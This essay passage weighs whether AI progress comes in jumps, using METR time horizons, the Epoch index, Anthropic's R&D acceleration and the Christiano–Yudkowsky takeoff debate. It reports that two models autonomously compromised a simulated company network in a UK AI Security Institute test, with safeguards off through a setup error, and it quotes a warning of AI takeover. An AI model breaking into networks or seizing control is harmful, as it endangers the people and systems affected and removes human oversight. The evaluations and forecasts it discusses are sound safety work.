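The second measure comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR rates the difficulty of a software task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so someone could not safely hand over work of that length. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but tasks had to be as short as 25 minutes for it to succeed 80 percent of the time.

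The horizon tends to grow exponentially, so researchers describe the trend by its doubling time. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He had thought there was a reasonable case for much faster progress in 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Progress did speed up, but without any very large jumps.

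The time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 looked like a jump. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released 73 days later, had one of about twelve. If the horizon had kept doubling every 135 days, it would have reached only 7.3 hours, so Opus 4.6 was about three months ahead of the trend. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model could have been anywhere from two months behind the trend to 14 months ahead of it.

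The interval is so wide because METR has few tasks that take people more than a day, and for many of the long ones it had to guess the human time. The problem got worse as models improved. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 that June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged the model roughly on trend, partly because of information from Anthropic. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. A test that models have nearly mastered can hide a jump, because a slightly better model and a far better one both get almost everything right.

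### The pace inside one company

Better evidence of a recent change comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR's best estimate, given in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

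Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic may have sped up more than its rivals, but METR also considered that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the change.

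Estimates of acceleration can depend heavily on the starting point, as the public index shows. GPT-5 set a record in August 2025, and GPT-5 Pro beat it by only 0.3 points two months later. The record rose by 15 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which implies almost no acceleration. If we start from GPT-5 Pro instead, it rose by 18 points a year, which implies a fair amount.

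METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. If the true pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI's help alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, and it found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

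If the extra progress was spread across many models, it was an acceleration rather than a jump. The extra progress began while AI systems still had obvious gaps, so a mild version of what Garfinkel calls the explosive aftermath seems to have started before the event it was supposed to follow.

People may also notice such a change late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-driven research.

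### The largest candidate jumps

Go is still the strongest candidate for a jump in the history of AI. Christiano at first thought AlphaGo was only a few years ahead of its time, but he raised his estimate during his 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky. He had been measuring skill in stones, the handicap a stronger player gives a weaker one. Yudkowsky objected that Elo ratings were the obvious measure.

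So Christiano recalculated the discontinuity using Elo ratings. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. AlphaGo's self-taught successor was about 3,200 points stronger than the leading program of 2012, which is 16 years of progress in five years, putting it 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for extra computing power and a little more because programs that learn by playing themselves tend to have inflated ratings. That left seven to nine years, though he later settled on about ten, which is substantial on AI Impacts' scale.

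AlphaZero may have been a jump on another measure, the ability of one system to learn several games. AI Impacts hasn't investigated this and asks whether anyone had been trying to improve on that measure beforehand. If nobody had, the case would be more like the Paris Gun than like a commercial technology that people were competing to improve.

Recent candidates are much smaller:

| Candidate | Measure | Progress ahead of trend |
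|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's self-taught successor (2017) | Strength at Go | About 10 years |
| First reasoning models (2024) | Epoch index | About 9 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Time horizon | About 3 months, very uncertain |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Exploiting software flaws | About 7 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | Epoch index | 3 to 5 months |

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which Epoch published in June 2026, reviewed the public evidence and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Seven months is far less than AI Impacts' threshold of ten years, but it can matter because, on METR's 2025 trend, it is enough for the time horizon to triple.

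Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch index, according to the November 2026 edition of Epoch's newsletter, against a previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. The trend line stood at about 168 that week, so Fable 5.2 was six points, or five months, ahead. Its score was at the top of the range that Epoch's method had allowed for the next record. Part of the lead probably came from a change in the index that the trend line did not reflect. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, had earlier put GPT-6 Astra at 166, three points below the newsletter's figure. If Fable 5.2's score includes the same three-point increase, its lead was closer to three months.

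The change is bigger on whole jobs. The best success rate on the Remote Labor Index had already risen from 2.5 to 15.8 percent by July 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3 percent for the new model and 21.3 percent for the next best model in the same comparison. If the earlier trend was a straight line from 2.5 to 21.3 percent over about a year, the extra 20 points amount to slightly more than a year of progress. If the trend was exponential, the success rate had been doubling about every four months, and the new model, with about twice the success rate of the next best, is only about four months ahead. An exponential can't continue for long on a measure that stops at 100 percent, but a straight line fits the early results badly, so the size of the step is unclear.

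The most dramatic result can't be measured on this scale, because a change from never succeeding to always succeeding gives no past rate of progress to compare with. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. Its report *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that both models compromised its hardest network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The models had their safeguards off and some extra access because of a setup error, and nobody was defending the network. AI Impacts suggests that an important jump should also show up on a wider measure, but GPT-6 Astra first scored 166 on the broader Epoch index, when the trend line that autumn was between 165 and 167. The network result therefore looks like a threshold that ordinary progress had reached.

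### What smooth trends can hide

The Epoch index is smooth partly because it combines many tests. If the score on one of 41 tests jumped from 0 to 100 percent, their simple average would rise by only 2.4 points. Lee's breakdown of GPT-6 Astra's score shows some of the variation within the total. The model set a record of 170 on mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. As with a network's loss, a smooth total is poor evidence of how any single ability has changed. It is better evidence that no new component has transformed a whole mind, since that would have raised scores on most of the 41 tests at once.

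Researchers may also favour tests on which progress is gradual. A test can contribute to a long trend only if several generations of models get intermediate scores on it. Researchers can learn almost nothing about which model is better from a test that every model fails, and if scores jump from very low to perfect in a single generation, the test is useful only briefly. Epoch says that the main limit on its study of acceleration was a shortage of tests that cover a wide enough range of models. A history of AI based only on tests with gradual progress would look smoother than the full history.

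The ease of checking answers has a similar effect. A computer can quickly mark a mathematics problem, but judging a year of university study, or a business that an AI has run for months, is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore build more tests with easily checked answers, and companies can train AI on similar problems. If the missing component mattered mainly for long, open-ended work, the trends might barely show that it was missing or when it arrived.

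Some evidence counts against a strong version of this criticism. Researchers keep designing tests that they hope models won't pass until someone makes a crucial discovery, and models keep passing them without any obvious discovery of that kind. The Remote Labor Index also wasn't designed to produce a smooth curve, since it consists of real jobs, each graded pass or fail. The success rate on it has risen quickly, but through several intermediate levels.

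Past trends could also be a poor guide because they describe the wrong kind of system. Past improvements in horse-drawn carriages would not have predicted much about cars, which came from a different line of inventions. Byrnes expects something similar in AI, with a new kind of learning algorithm that doesn't descend from language models. Smooth progress in language models would not be evidence against this.

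A change in design doesn't have to produce a jump in performance, though. Early cars were only a little better than horses, because people began buying them about as soon as they were worth having. Transformers, the design behind modern language models, replaced an older kind of network, but the attention mechanism they rely on had been introduced about three years earlier. Plots of how well the best models predicted text show no obvious break when transformers arrived, only a possible change of slope. In a public race to train a small language model, contestants cut the training time fifteenfold with 21 innovations, an average speedup of about 14 percent from each.

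These examples suggest that a jump is less likely when many people can see and use the inferior early versions. Early versions of Byrnes's algorithm might be too unimpressive to compete commercially with language models. If so, like Bostrom's general reasoner, they would not affect the record of the best systems until they were about to overtake it, and people watching the Epoch index would have no warning.

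### Why a jump can look larger than it was

Pass-or-fail scoring can make steady improvement look sudden, as it does when arithmetic answers must be exactly right. Breaking into a network takes many steps, so models that get further each year would all score zero until one completed every step. A record of how far each attempt got would show whether GPT-5.6 Sol nearly succeeded or failed early. A near success would suggest a much smaller change than an early failure would.

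Tests spaced widely in difficulty have much the same effect. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. A model beat the hardest network within eight months. With one easy test and one very hard one, even steady progress would appear as two sudden events. Researchers would need networks of intermediate difficulty to distinguish steady progress from jumps.

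The timing of releases can also make steady progress look like a jump. If a company's internal models improve steadily by 14 points a year but it releases one only every six months, the public sees no change for half a year and then a jump of seven points. Anthropic made Mythos Preview available only to selected organisations in April, then made a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, generally available in June. In the public record, Fable 5 was almost exactly on trend.

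Releasing a model late can hide a jump in capability as well as create the appearance of one. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, 47 days before it published them at the model's release. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 alongside Mythos 5.2. If Fable 5.2 was equally far along by 23 September, its score of 174 should be compared with the trend line for September rather than November. That would put it about eight points above the trend instead of six, and almost seven months ahead instead of five, before any correction for changes in the index.

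Some models never enter the public record. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* notes that independent testers couldn't evaluate Mythos 5 because Anthropic hadn't released it publicly. Fable 5 was also difficult to score because its safeguards passed some questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which one group of testers saw happen on roughly 8 percent of tasks. Testers had to decide whether to count those answers, so the same release could score higher or lower depending on who tested it.

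### How the forecasts have fared

Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on a prediction that would separate their views, but they recorded one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Christiano gave less than an 8 percent chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16 percent. AI models reached it in July 2025. This result is modest evidence, favouring Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, and it concerns the speed of progress in mathematics more than whether progress comes in jumps.

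Christiano's view of how useful incomplete models could be has held up better than Yudkowsky's. In their 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky said GPT-3 had few applications because it was "not quite right and not quite complete", and compared it to a self-driving car that handles 99 percent of situations but has almost no economic value. Christiano thought GPT-3's main problem was that it was still stupid, so better models would be worth more even if they remained incomplete. Since then, models with no long-term memory have become valuable products.

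In 2023 Christiano suggested using AI's revenue to score the two views. Suppose someone who expects a fast takeoff thinks AI's yearly revenue before the final leap will be between $10 million and $10 trillion, with equal probability for each of the six tenfold steps in that range. Once revenue passes $1 billion, two of the six possibilities are ruled out, and the odds should shift toward a slow takeoff by a factor of 1.5. At $100 billion, four are ruled out and the total factor is 3.

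Spending on AI has passed that level. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the chipmaker Nvidia had taken in $115.8 billion in a single quarter, about 93 percent of it from data centres. This is what companies spend on AI rather than what AI earns, but Christiano had said cost might be the more reliable measure.

Byrnes rejected the whole calculation. He doesn't regard language models as early versions of AGI, so his belief in a fast takeoff implies nothing about how much they will earn. Christiano answered that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must think that lesser AI won't transform the world first, so high enough revenue would be evidence against a fast takeoff. He seems right, but Byrnes could accept that language models will matter as much as the internet did and still expect AGI to arrive suddenly, so the revenue so far is only weak evidence against him.

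AI has so far had little effect on total economic output. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, and that data centres and the stock market boom together have raised it by about 0.6 percent. He calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". This is consistent with Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would have little effect on output before it became dangerous. It is also consistent with Christiano's forecast, since he expected the four-year doubling only once AI was far more capable.

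AI research offers a more direct comparison. Christiano predicted that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was excellent, and METR's estimates match this closely. AI's help may have raised Anthropic's pace by around 70 percent, yet METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Yudkowsky could reply that his threshold comes later, when AI systems can keep the process going without people. None of the measured trends has reached that point, so they can't show whether he is wrong.

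Christiano has become much more worried about the near future. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) quotes him telling an audience in Toronto that there is a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Such a takeover could happen even if every measure of AI capability had risen smoothly until then, but it fits less well with the idea that faster economic growth would provide years of warning. For world output to double over the four years before a takeover in late 2029, it would have to grow by about 25 percent a year from late 2026, compared with about 3 percent now. A takeover by then would therefore probably come before the four-year doubling was complete, as Yudkowsky had warned.
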